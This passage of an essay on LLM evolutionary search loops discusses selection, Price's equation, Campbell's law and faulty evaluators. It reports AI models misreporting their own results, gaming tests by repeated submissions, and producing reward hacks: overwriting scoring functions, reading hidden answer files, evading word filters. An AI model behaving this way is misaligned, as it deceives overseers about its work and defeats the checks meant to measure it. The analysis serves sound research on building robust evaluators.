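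Quantilizers thus reverse the selector claim. Safety comes from the generator, and the design restrains the selector because it is not fully trusted. But valuable discoveries are usually very unlikely under the base distribution, so a rule that stays close to that distribution will seldom find them.

### Why a loop can go further

A loop that builds on its results can exceed the limit of *n*. Suppose a good training method needs ten changes made in a fixed order, and the LLM has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one in any edit. The chance of getting all ten in one independent attempt is 1 in 10^20. A loop that keeps each change as soon as it appears needs about 100 edits per change, or about 1,000 in total.

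This works only if every change raises the score by itself. If the score stays flat until the tenth change is in place, the loop does not select for the first nine, and the odds go back to 1 in 10^20. Small faults that raise the score can accumulate in the same way.

### When copying works against selection

Retention adds a complication that best-of-*n* sampling doesn't have. The LLM makes new variants by rewriting old ones, and a rewrite can lose what the selector favoured. The American geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects:

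change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait a parent has, *w* is its number of offspring, *w̄* is the average number of offspring, and Δ*z* is the offspring's average trait value minus the parent's. Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. So the first term is the effect of selection, and the second, an average over parents weighted by their number of offspring, is the effect of transmission.

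Suppose half of the training methods in a database include an unusual but useful step (*z* = 1) and half do not (*z* = 0). The methods with the step score better, so the loop uses each of them as a parent twice and each of the others once, an average of 1.5 offspring per method. But when the LLM rewrites a method that has the step, it leaves the step out 30% of the time.

- Selection: the covariance is 1 − (1.5 × 0.5) = 0.25, and 0.25/1.5 = +0.167.
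- Transmission: half of the parents have two offspring each and lose 0.3 of the trait, so 0.5 × 2 × (−0.3)/1.5 = −0.2.

The share of methods with the step falls from 50% to about 46.7%, even though the selector favours it two to one. Out of 100 parents, the 50 with the step leave 100 offspring, of which 70 still have it. The other 50 parents leave 50 offspring without it, so 70 of the 150 offspring have the step, or about 46.7%.

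If the same rates continue, the decline stops at 40%, where the two terms cancel. Stronger selection raises that level but cannot remove the loss. Even if only methods with the step became parents, 30% of each new generation would lack it.

Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing until someone measures its terms. It also assumes that offspring replace their parents, but AlphaEvolve's database can keep a high-scoring parent unchanged until something displaces it. A careless rewrite therefore doesn't destroy the original. It does harm the search that continues from the rewrite, because many of the descendants have to find the lost step again.

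### Mutation bias in living things

For most of the twentieth century, biologists had a good reason to ignore the transmission term for genes, because a letter of human DNA mutates only about once in 100 million copies. Around 1930, Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane argued that such a weak force could not push a population against selection. Most of their successors concluded that mutation supplies raw material without influencing the direction of evolution. That argument does not apply to an LLM, which can rewrite half a program in one step.

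In biology, mutation can also influence evolution by determining which useful variants arise first. *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus, 2001) models a population that can improve through either of two mutations, one more frequent and the other more advantageous. When useful mutations are rare, each one's chance of taking over the population is roughly proportional to its rate times its advantage. If one mutation is ten times as frequent as the other and half as advantageous, it takes over about five times in six. When mutations are plentiful, both appear early and compete directly, and the more advantageous one usually takes over.

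In *Mutation Bias Shapes the Spectrum of Adaptive Substitutions* (2022), Alejandro Cano and colleagues looked for the effect in thousands of protein changes that had helped baker's yeast, the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis to adapt. In all three, the kinds of mutation that occur more often were also more common among these changes, roughly in proportion. In their simulations, this influence shrank as the supply of mutations grew.

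Every change in those data had passed a very demanding selector, yet the changes still reflect which mutations arose in the first place. The effect may be weaker in an automated loop, because natural populations lose most useful mutations by chance while they are still rare, whereas a loop reliably keeps any program with a higher score. A loop that tests thousands of variants will also test many of the kinds of edit its LLM makes often. But it will probably not test an edit that the LLM makes once in a million attempts, just as a small population can go a long time without a rare mutation.

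### Evolutionary search against independent sampling

Researchers can easily measure what retention adds to best-of-*n* sampling. They can compare the best result from an evolutionary loop with the best of a set of variants drawn independently from the LLM, using the same evaluator and budget for both.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, with simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper. Each method had $20 of LLM use per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Showing the LLM a random choice of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may explain some of these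 results. On one problem, an uncertainty inequality, all the methods reached the same bound of 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all the methods improved the bound to 0.3482.

An evolutionary search uses more tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) per proposal than independent sampling, because its prompts include earlier programs. Comparing the two at equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolution a larger budget. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) recalculated the token budgets of 600 logged runs, which covered three evolutionary methods on five tasks. One evolutionary proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples. With equal token budgets, and after they removed programs that had exploited errors in the evaluators, evolution was ahead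 by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and by 23% to 28% in the other three.

All three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that a long series of edits to a good program works better on Heilbronn, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. One would expect this from the arithmetic of ten separate changes. Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling did clearly worse on their version of the problem, scoring 0.0334 against ShinkaEvolve's 0.0356.

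I would not conclude from this that evolution is an illusion on the other tasks.

Five percent is a large margin in mathematics, where a record may depend on the fifth digit. In packing 26 circles into a square, Gideoni and colleagues' independent samples reached a total radius of 2.632, just short of AlphaEvolve's result, while ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve with 2.63598, only 0.15% more than the samples. Oved and colleagues also call their margins lower bounds, because evolution was still improving at the end of the comparison, after sampling had stopped.

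*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested a minimal form of retention. Its method prompts the LLM for a batch of edits to the best program so far, keeps the best of the batch if it scores at least as well, and repeats, with no database and no protection for unusual programs. At equal numbers of LLM responses, it beat independent sampling on circle packing and found the best single result on a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping functions. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. Each method had only three runs, but the circle-packing result suggests that much of the benefit of evolution comes from simply editing the best program.

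The best split of a budget between many short runs and a few long ones also varies. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), an earlier paper by Oved's team, one method was the worst of three on a network-planning task when each ran once and the best when each ran forty times. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) compared one long evolutionary run with various numbers of restarts. On equations where tiny errors in the data greatly change the answer, the evolutionary schedules performed similarly, with one run and ten restarts slightly ahead.

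The least favourable evidence for loops comes from *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an independent researcher's study of a loop that follows the scientific method. An LLM agent states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes code, tests it and explains the difference between the predicted and actual scores. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. The loop produced one that beat a standard tool. Smith then ran ten versions of the loop, most with some component removed, to see which parts had helped. Seven of the ten failed to beat the best of 15 independent draws. The full version averaged 0.79 on the development test, where the best of 15 draws would average 0.85, and it used seven to eight times as many tokens as the draws.

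A loop with a minimal prompt did clearly better, scoring 0.89. But on a held-out test that none of the loops had optimised for, its best algorithm scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best algorithm from any loop and 0.876 for the best independent draw. Smith concludes that such agents sample, select and remix what the model learned in training. That conclusion is broad for a study of one LLM and one task, but the near tie on the held-out test is hard to explain if the loops had found algorithms well beyond what the LLM can produce directly.

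These comparisons all include selection, since independent sampling also keeps the highest-scoring program. They show that retention adds little to selection on many tasks. On those tasks, the limit of *n* applies to what the loop achieves. If the best of 8,000 independent programs is about as good as the evolved one, the LLM could already write a program of that quality about once in several thousand attempts.

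### Changing the generator under a fixed evaluator

Training the generator during the search has had mixed results so far. When Beck and colleagues adjusted their LLM's weights according to the scores of its programs, the average program improved but the best one did not, and leaving the weights alone gave better discoveries. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the model converged on simple ideas that worked fairly reliably. Evolutionary search did much better in that study, raising a training method's score from 48.0% to 69.4% within ten rounds, although the LLMs' ideas tended to stop improving early.

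Both can happen under the formulas because filtering benefits from a generator whose typical proposal is sound, whereas discovery depends on rare, exceptionally good proposals. Training that makes an LLM more consistent can therefore help filtering while making discovery less likely.

Replacing the LLM can have a larger effect. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, and every run of both models ended up shortening the training schedule. Claude Fable introduced new ideas, though it was scored the same way.

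### A training method that the models did not find

A harder test is whether a loop can find an idea that people have found but its LLM has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. After a failed attempt, the model receives feedback and uses it to re-evaluate the same attempt word by word. Training then moves the model towards that better-informed evaluation.

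GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and described the results misleadingly.

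People had found the better method, so the task was possible. One explanation, based on the coverage formula, is that training runs take a lot of compute, which keeps *n* small. If a full experiment took 100 processor-hours, the budget would allow 30, and a model would need about a 10% chance of success per experiment to have a 95% chance of finding something comparable.

Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of its result, so missing ideas were not the only obstacle. One of them, Fable 5.1, started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. In the filtering formula, this is a sound variant failing its test, because a good idea with faulty code scores like a bad idea. The generator therefore has to implement ideas properly as well as propose them. Epoch AI tested only one method, and Owen and Bye expect newer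 models to keep improving quickly, so the result describes the models of 2026 rather than a permanent limit.

### When the selector claim holds

The mathematics gives the claim three conditions, and each of them refers to the generator.

1. Bad variants must pass very rarely compared with how often the generator produces good ones. If 1% of proposals are sound and 90% of those pass, then for 95% of the kept variants to be sound, the selector can pass at most about one unsound variant in 2,000. If 20% of proposals are sound, it can pass one in 84.
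2. A good variant must be within reach. Either the budget allows about 3/*p* tries, or the loop can get there through smaller changes that each raise the score.
3. Rewriting must not remove favoured traits faster than selection spreads them. In the example with Price's equation, where selection favours the useful step two to one and half of the methods have it, the LLM can drop the step from at most a quarter of its rewrites before the step starts to decline. A loop can relax this condition by storing its best variants unchanged.

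AlphaEvolve's search for a way to multiply 4×4 matrices nearly met all three conditions. A program can check exactly whether a proposed method gives the right product, each check takes little computation, and the score rises with every multiplication saved, which can guide the search.

Selection is less able to make up for poor proposals in the honesty loop. If five agents each test one training method every half hour for 48 hours, they can test 480 methods. That gives them a 95% chance of testing at least one good method only if at least one proposal in about 160 is good. At exactly that rate, if the test passes 90% of good methods, it can pass no more than about one bad method in 3,400 for 95% of the kept methods to be sound. An honesty test that has to infer a model's beliefs from its answers is unlikely to be that accurate, so what the loop keeps would still depend heavily on the quality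 of the LLM's proposals.

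## What is kept when the selector measures the wrong thing?

The filtering formula accounts only for how often a selector errs. Many selectors also err in a consistent direction because they respond to something other than what people want. A loop with such a selector keeps moving in that direction, since each cycle builds on variants that earlier cycles wrongly kept. Campbell described this problem in science, and most of his account also applies to automated loops.

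### What else selects a belief

In his last paper, in *Evolution and Cognition*, Campbell argued that an object is at best one of several selectors of people's beliefs about it. The others include people's interests and the history of earlier beliefs. He gave the example of the shark and the killer whale, which look alike partly because the laws of hydrodynamics helped to shape both. Their need for speed to catch prey and their different ancestors also shaped them. The same laws shaped the equations in a physics textbook, as did the habits of pencil-and-paper mathematics.

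Knowledge also needs something to carry it, such as a brain, a book or a research community, and the carrier has its own requirements. Campbell's example is a stone mosaic mural of a street scene. The size of the stones limits the detail, they come only in natural colours, the cement shows between them, and the wall is flat. The picture is therefore a compromise between the street and the materials. Smaller stones and more transparent cement would make it more accurate, but some distortion would always remain, because a completely flexible material could not hold a picture together.

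A scientific community is also a carrier, and it has to keep going as a group before it can improve anyone's understanding of the world. It must attract recruits who will put up with years of drudgery, find jobs for them, and get its journals published, bought and read. It may have to honour people who hold the group together, even if their science doesn't merit it. Its leaders may use their power to protect their own theories from younger rivals.

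Campbell still saw value in science because he thought experiments and contests of prediction give the world more influence over what is selected.

The form in which candidates are stored also affects what automated loops keep. AlphaEvolve stores mathematical objects as programs, and Georgiev and colleagues point out that many elegant objects have short descriptions in code, while countless untidy ones may not. They see this as an advantage because it steers the search away from untidy objects that are only slightly better than their neighbours. But if the best object is untidy, it is at a disadvantage unrelated to its score. The mathematicians mostly had the programs search for objects instead of describing them, which should reduce this bias.

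### When people rely on an indicator

A vicarious selector such as the liking for sweet things can fail without itself changing, if something sweet is no longer a source of food. Chemists discovered saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. Sheffield and Roby (1950), in *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste*, found that hungry rats would still learn a task to get it.

Campbell saw a similar problem in government statistics. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid a company according to how much its pupils' test scores rose. The company taught the pupils questions from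 the test, which made the scores a worse measure of what they knew and also made the lessons worse.

The company had a motive, but the same thing can happen without one. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a computer model of 100 laboratories. One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true, and a laboratory detects a true effect 80% of the time. Laboratories that put more effort into each study get fewer false positives but complete fewer studies. Journals publish new results only if they are positive. In each round an old laboratory closes, and the laboratory with the best publication record in a random sample founds a new one, which copies its methods with small changes.

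Under the model's formulas, where effort runs from 1 to 100, a laboratory with an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5% and starts about 0.63 studies per round. At an effort of 1, the false-positive rate is 67%, but the laboratory starts a study every round. The high-effort laboratory publishes about 0.08 results per round, 36% of them false, while the low-effort laboratory publishes 0.68, 88% of them false. Because the low-effort laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much, its methods spread, and effort in the population falls towards the minimum.

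The careless laboratory makes more true discoveries per round than the careful one, 0.08 against 0.05, so publication counts do carry some information about true discoveries. But they also include false results, which should be subtracted. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat each other's studies, with severe penalties for results that failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but did not stop it.

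The model leaves out much that keeps real scientists careful, such as pride in their work. But Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power, covering social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had only about a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although methodologists complained about low power throughout.

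A discovery loop has much the same structure, with programs in place of laboratories and the evaluator's score in place of the publication record. It can also go wrong faster, because it may run thousands of cycles before anyone looks at the results.

### Impossible scores in mathematics

Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluator without doing what it was meant to measure. Georgiev and colleagues encountered it on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and an earlier proof had shown that the overlap score could not exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. The search always ended with a highly irregular function whose estimated overlap was badly wrong, giving it an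 impossibly high score.

For related problems, the mathematicians allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed size, which are easy to integrate correctly. AlphaEvolve then improved the published bounds. The mathematicians did not return to the first problem, but say they would now set it up the same way.

Another case involved triangles in graphs. A graph with a given share of all possible edges must have at least a certain share of all possible triangles. The mathematicians asked for 100 graphs that would trace this minimum across the whole range of edge shares. They plotted each graph as a point, with its share of edges on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and smaller areas scored better.

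AlphaEvolve soon produced an area smaller than the true minimum. The correct curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arc passes below the arc, through combinations that no graph can have. The winning programs placed their points where these lines cut off as much area as possible.

The repair used two facts about graphs. Removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of edges. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of the lines. This area cannot be smaller than the true area, so only better graphs could improve the score. The search then converged on the correct curve.

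In both cases the mathematicians recognised the hack because they knew a limit that no valid score could exceed. Without such a limit, a slightly inflated score on an open problem would look like a discovery. Campbell remarks that a detailed pattern in a radar reflection makes the presence of an aircraft more plausible, unless the radar's own machinery could have produced the pattern. A high score likewise deserves less trust if some feature of the evaluator would explain it.

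On other problems, the mathematicians designed the evaluator to block tricks they could foresee:

- They searched for infinite cylinders that all touch one another, and required every contact to lie within a box of side 100. Otherwise, nearly parallel cylinders could have exploited numerical errors.
- They searched for a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The evaluator divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that bunching corners together would not improve the score.

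A more accurate evaluator can be slower, however, and so test fewer variants in the same time. Closing a loophole may therefore also lower the chance of finding anything good. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but "leaky" evaluator, which rounded its numbers, with a slower one that used exact fractions. On a problem about polynomials, they compromised by using a coarse check during the search and a finer one on the results.

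An evaluator can also score candidates accurately but at the wrong scale. One problem is to find how few distinct sums and distinct products a set of *N* numbers can have at once, in arithmetic modulo a prime, as *N* grows. The best known constructions give about *N*^1.5. With primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The mathematicians analysed the construction and concluded that the gain came from *N* being fairly small and would be negligible for very large sets.

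### Faulty evaluators in shared benchmarks

Many groups test their systems on the same tasks, so one faulty evaluator can distort the results of several. While adapting such tasks for *AgentDiscover*, its developers found that several of the evaluators accepted programs that had not solved the problem:

| Task | What the program did | Its score | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from a signal | Returned two values instead of a whole signal | 0.926 | 0.727 for the true signal |
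| Reordering a table so that an LLM can reuse earlier computation | Discarded the table and repeated one long row | 0.994 | 0.737 for the best real reordering found |
| Balancing work between processors | Read the file of future workloads | 0.44 | 0.25 without reading it |
| Balancing work between processors | Contained answers copied from earlier printed output | 0.201 | 0.153 for the best honest program |

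(The two load-balancing rows use different measures.)

The evaluators for the signal and table tasks originally checked that they could read the output, but not that it met the requirements, so the developers added checks of the output's size and contents. Some evaluators also ran the submitted program in the same process that computed the score, so a program could replace the scoring function or print a score of one billion, which the evaluator accepted. The corrected versions run the program separately and take only its proposed solution.

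The load-balancing task was harder to secure. A program was supposed to predict the next workload. The agent's workspace did not contain the answers, but the submitted program ran where it could open the file that did. A filter for forbidden words did not prevent this, because a program can assemble a file name from pieces. Programs also printed their inputs, the evaluator returned the printed text as feedback, and later programs included the answers. The developers removed the private data from where programs run and stopped returning printed text.

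They did not fix one known fault. The signal task rewards smoothness so strongly that an over-smoothed output can score higher than the exact signal, but changing the formula would have made the new scores impossible to compare with those in earlier papers. This is a clear example of what Campbell meant by the requirements of a scientific community. Researchers' need for a common way to compare their systems helped to keep in use a measure that its users knew was wrong.

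### How one inflated score spreads

In an evolutionary loop, a wrongly accepted program also affects later programs. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) explain in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that high-scoring programs become parents more often, so a program with a false high score passes its trick on to many descendants. If it dominates the choice of parents, the rest of the search is nearly useless.

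The settings of their system, Vesper, show how quickly this could happen. Vesper has five islands, each with at most five programs. It draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is a single program. After every 50 new programs, it copies the best ones to neighbouring islands. No program with a valid score could displace one with an impossibly high score. Such a program would immediately become the usual parent on its own island and could reach all the others within a few rounds of copying.

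Vesper addresses this with a second check. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. They ran each setting twice. With GPT-5.2-Codex as the generator, the second agent rejected 7.8% of programs, and 16.6% when the generator could also consult records of earlier attempts. With the cheaper and weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the second agent rejected none.

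The runs without the check support this difference. GPT-5.2-Codex's highest scores were above ten billion. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88, so those scores were false. The weaker model's highest scores, about 2.636, were valid.

This complicates the selector claim. The same evaluator scored both models, but its flaw did damage only when the generator could exploit it. The model's freedom to act probably mattered as well. Ishibashi and colleagues also used GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve in which the model answers prompts but cannot open files or run code itself. It wrote about 1,500 programs per run in that system, and none produced an impossible score.

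It is less clear whether the second check improved the search. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but after they discarded all scores above 3, that model's best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without the check. When the model could consult earlier attempts, its best valid score was slightly lower with the check. The weaker model also did worse with it, reaching 2.627 instead of 2.636, perhaps because the check used part of the budget.

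The false scores therefore didn't ruin these searches, possibly because Vesper draws 30% of its parents from lower-scoring programs. A simple upper limit was enough to identify the false scores afterwards, but it would not have caught a program that falsely reported 2.637. A reader of the code might notice that kind of hack. However, nobody measured how often the second agent was wrong, so its value against such cases is unknown.

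### Why more search makes a flaw costlier

An evaluator flaw that is harmless in a short search can ruin a long one. Suppose a loop keeps the variant with the highest score, and one attempt in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives a worthless variant the top score. The evaluator measures the worth of all other variants exactly, and their worth is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

| Attempts | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average true worth of the winner |
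|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0 |

More search improves the result up to about 100 attempts and then makes it worse, even though the winner's score keeps rising. Someone watching only the score could not tell when to stop. With a capable generator, the results may start getting worse after fewer attempts, because a model that can read the evaluator's code does not have to find the bug by chance.

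Long searches also exaggerate results when the evaluator has no bug but its scores are noisy, because the highest of many noisy scores probably belongs to a lucky variant. In the loop that looks for ways to make a small model lie less, suppose the model is honest 80% of the time and none of the 480 proposed training methods changes that. If each test draws 400 fresh questions, chance alone will spread the scores with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 480 will score about 86%, so the loop will record a gain of six points from a method that has no effect.

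This bias grows slowly with the number of methods. With 4,800 methods, the best useless one would score about 87%. If some methods work, the winner will usually be better than average, but its score will still tend to overstate how much better. An agent can also produce the bias deliberately by submitting the same method repeatedly, as some did in Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments.

Retention makes the problem worse, because once the loop has recorded 86%, a later method has to beat that score. A method that really raised honesty to 83% would score above 86% only about 5% of the time, so the loop would usually discard a real improvement and keep a useless method that had been lucky.

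The usual remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. The second score has no upward bias, because nobody selected the method for doing well on those questions. In the example, it would drop to about 80%. But if the loop retests many methods this way and keeps whichever does best on the second test, that test has become part of the selector and the bias returns.

Another remedy is to react less to each result. Campbell's example in *Evolution and Cognition* is a New England fruit tree, whose timing follows a few simple rules about temperature and daylight. A late frost sometimes destroys a whole year's crop. The species still does better if its rules stay the same after most such years, because rules adjusted to every unusual season would fit the past but fail in the next ordinary spring. A discovery loop can do the same by requiring a larger improvement, or several tests, before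 replacing a variant that has done well for a long time.

### How strict can a selector be?

Selectors differ in how many errors they let through. An LLM that judges whether an argument looks right may accept a well-written mistake. A numerical evaluator is stricter but may have the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues found. Exact arithmetic closes some of those. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter still, because it verifies every step against fixed rules of logic, however convincing the proof sounds. It rejects a step made invalid by a wrong sign, which is easy to overlook in a long calculation, where everything after it can seem reasonable.

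A strict selector can also introduce bias. Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, AlphaProof, to turn one of their results about three-dimensional Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) into a Lean proof. This worked because the argument was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained everything it needed. The four-dimensional result involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. A loop that kept only formally proved results would have discarded the four-dimensional result, although it was also correct. Lean's library would have limited which parts of mathematics the loop could keep, much as the stones in Campbell's mosaic limit what the picture can show.

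A better library and stronger proof-writing models will reduce that bias, but a proof checker still won't measure whether a statement is worthwhile. It accepts 2 + 3 = 5 as readily as the solution to a famous problem. Georgiev and colleagues chose their 67 problems from the mathematical literature, which a proof checker could not have done. A loop with a proof checker as its only selector could fill its database with true but useless statements.

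## Which value judgements do people make before and after the search?

A proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is useful, so people have to decide what the search should work on. They also write the evaluator, or approve one that an LLM has written, and decide how much evidence to require for a variant. After the search, they choose what to publish.

### Choosing the area and the question

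In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) distinguishes between setting a research area, choosing a specific question within it, and choosing which outputs to report. In earlier demonstrations of AI research systems, people usually set the area and chose the outputs. The developers of The AI Scientist-v2, for example, picked the most promising of its papers to submit to a workshop.

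Fujimura described the research area in a sentence or two, let an AI agent choose the question, and reported all five runs of the finished system. In each run, the agent listed at least 15 questions and discarded those that failed certain checks, such as whether public data could settle the answer. It scored the rest on criteria Fujimura had chosen (impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability) and picked the question with the highest total. A second model criticised the five best questions. The agent carried out the study and wrote a paper, and a third model reran the analysis and reviewed the draft.

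All five runs produced a revised paper without research advice from a person. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment, and chose topics such as tree cover, crop diversity and wetlands. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but gave them low marks for novelty.

The choice of area seems to have mattered a great deal. Fujimura kept revising the agent's instructions during 13 earlier development runs. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent proposed studies of caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting themes such as societal problems that open data could reveal. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates were about societal problems, and the agent chose to study how chemicals in drinking water are monitored. The added sentence may not explain the whole shift,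 because the same revision told the agent to write for people who work on the problem and not to take topics from its own resource limits.

That sentence was in the generator's prompt. It influenced which questions the agent proposed, before any were scored, but the priority it expressed was Fujimura's.

The checks also influenced the topics. The agents had to use a recent technology whose outputs were public and to test their answers against public data. Four of the five studies used the same kind of numerical summaries of satellite images. An important problem without public data would have failed the checks. The honesty loop has a similar bias, because its test covers only plain factual propositions, where a lie is easy to identify.

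### From an intention to an evaluator

After choosing a question, people still need an evaluator that measures what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 university mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems of their own and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Researchers at Google DeepMind interviewed them and analysed their messages and logs.

A participant usually began with a short description of the problem. An AI assistant turned it into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. The participant then ran these on a small scale, looked at the scores and at pictures of the results, and asked for changes. One mathematician deliberately spent little time working out what to ask for, expecting it to be easier to correct the assistant's guess. This saves effort, but an LLM then writes the first version of the evaluator, and the LLM's choices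 remain unless the mathematician notices a problem.

Some of those choices are hard even for an expert. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) as possible. The score did not reflect whether an incomplete solution was close. The participant considered partial credit, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

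The size of the penalty affects which solutions the search favours. Suppose the search minimises the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty for every missed edge. With a penalty of 0.1, five hyperplanes that miss nine edges score 5.9 and beat six that miss none. With any penalty above 1, leaving out a hyperplane worsens the score if even one edge goes unsliced as a result. A low penalty lets the search pass through incomplete solutions more easily, but it may also stop at one.

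Before a full experiment started, a critique agent checked the set-up for reward hacks the AlphaEvolve team already knew about. It was good at finding common hacks, but new ones still appeared during the runs. In one, the program created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls reward hacking a frequent failure but gives no rate. It also does not compare experiments with and without the critique agent, so it does not show how many hacks the agent prevented.

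Seeing results changed what the participants asked for. They often ran a short experiment, watched the results, and restarted it with a different evaluator before starting a run of several days. Some changes closed loopholes, and others made a requirement explicit, as when a participant asked for the best score "that has no violations". Another participant let a search continue after it had found good solutions, to see whether simpler ones would emerge. The final evaluator in such a project therefore depends partly on what the generator produced under earlier ones. Revising the evaluator can correct a mistake, but it can also fit the evaluator to whatever the search finds.

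*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that can automate most of this step. A person writes a research brief. One agent turns the brief into an experimental design, and a second reviews it. A third writes two evaluators, one for the search and one for the final result, and an AI judge checks that they are scientifically faithful and use separate data. If the design is based on a misreading of the brief, both evaluators will measure the same wrong thing, and using separate data will not prevent this.

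### How much evidence is enough?

After the evaluator returns a score, someone has to decide whether the score is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this decision always involves values. Rudner looked for a value judgement inside the science because critics could dismiss the one other philosophers had pointed to, the choice of problems, as happening before the science began. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

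Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Decision theory turns it into a rule. If *p* is the probability that a variant is good, keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of wrongly accepting. Discarding it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of wrongly rejecting. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting).

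If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as costly, the threshold is 0.99.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate card payments. In his example, a bank that approves a payment loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and costs the bank $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should approve a $50 payment if it is at least 77% sure the payment is legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% sure.

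In the loop that searches for ways to make a small model lie less, the harm a mistake does depends on what happens to the method next. Suppose again that 1% of the proposed methods work and each test passes 90% of the good methods and 5% of the bad ones. Suppose also that the tests' errors are independent and a method must pass every test. The requirements for three possible uses follow. The ratios comparing the harm from different mistakes are only illustrations.

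| Use of the method | Cost of wrongly accepting : wrongly rejecting | Threshold | Tests needed | Probability that a method passing them is good | Good methods that pass them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for later methods | 1 : 10 | 0.09 | 1 | 15% | 90% |
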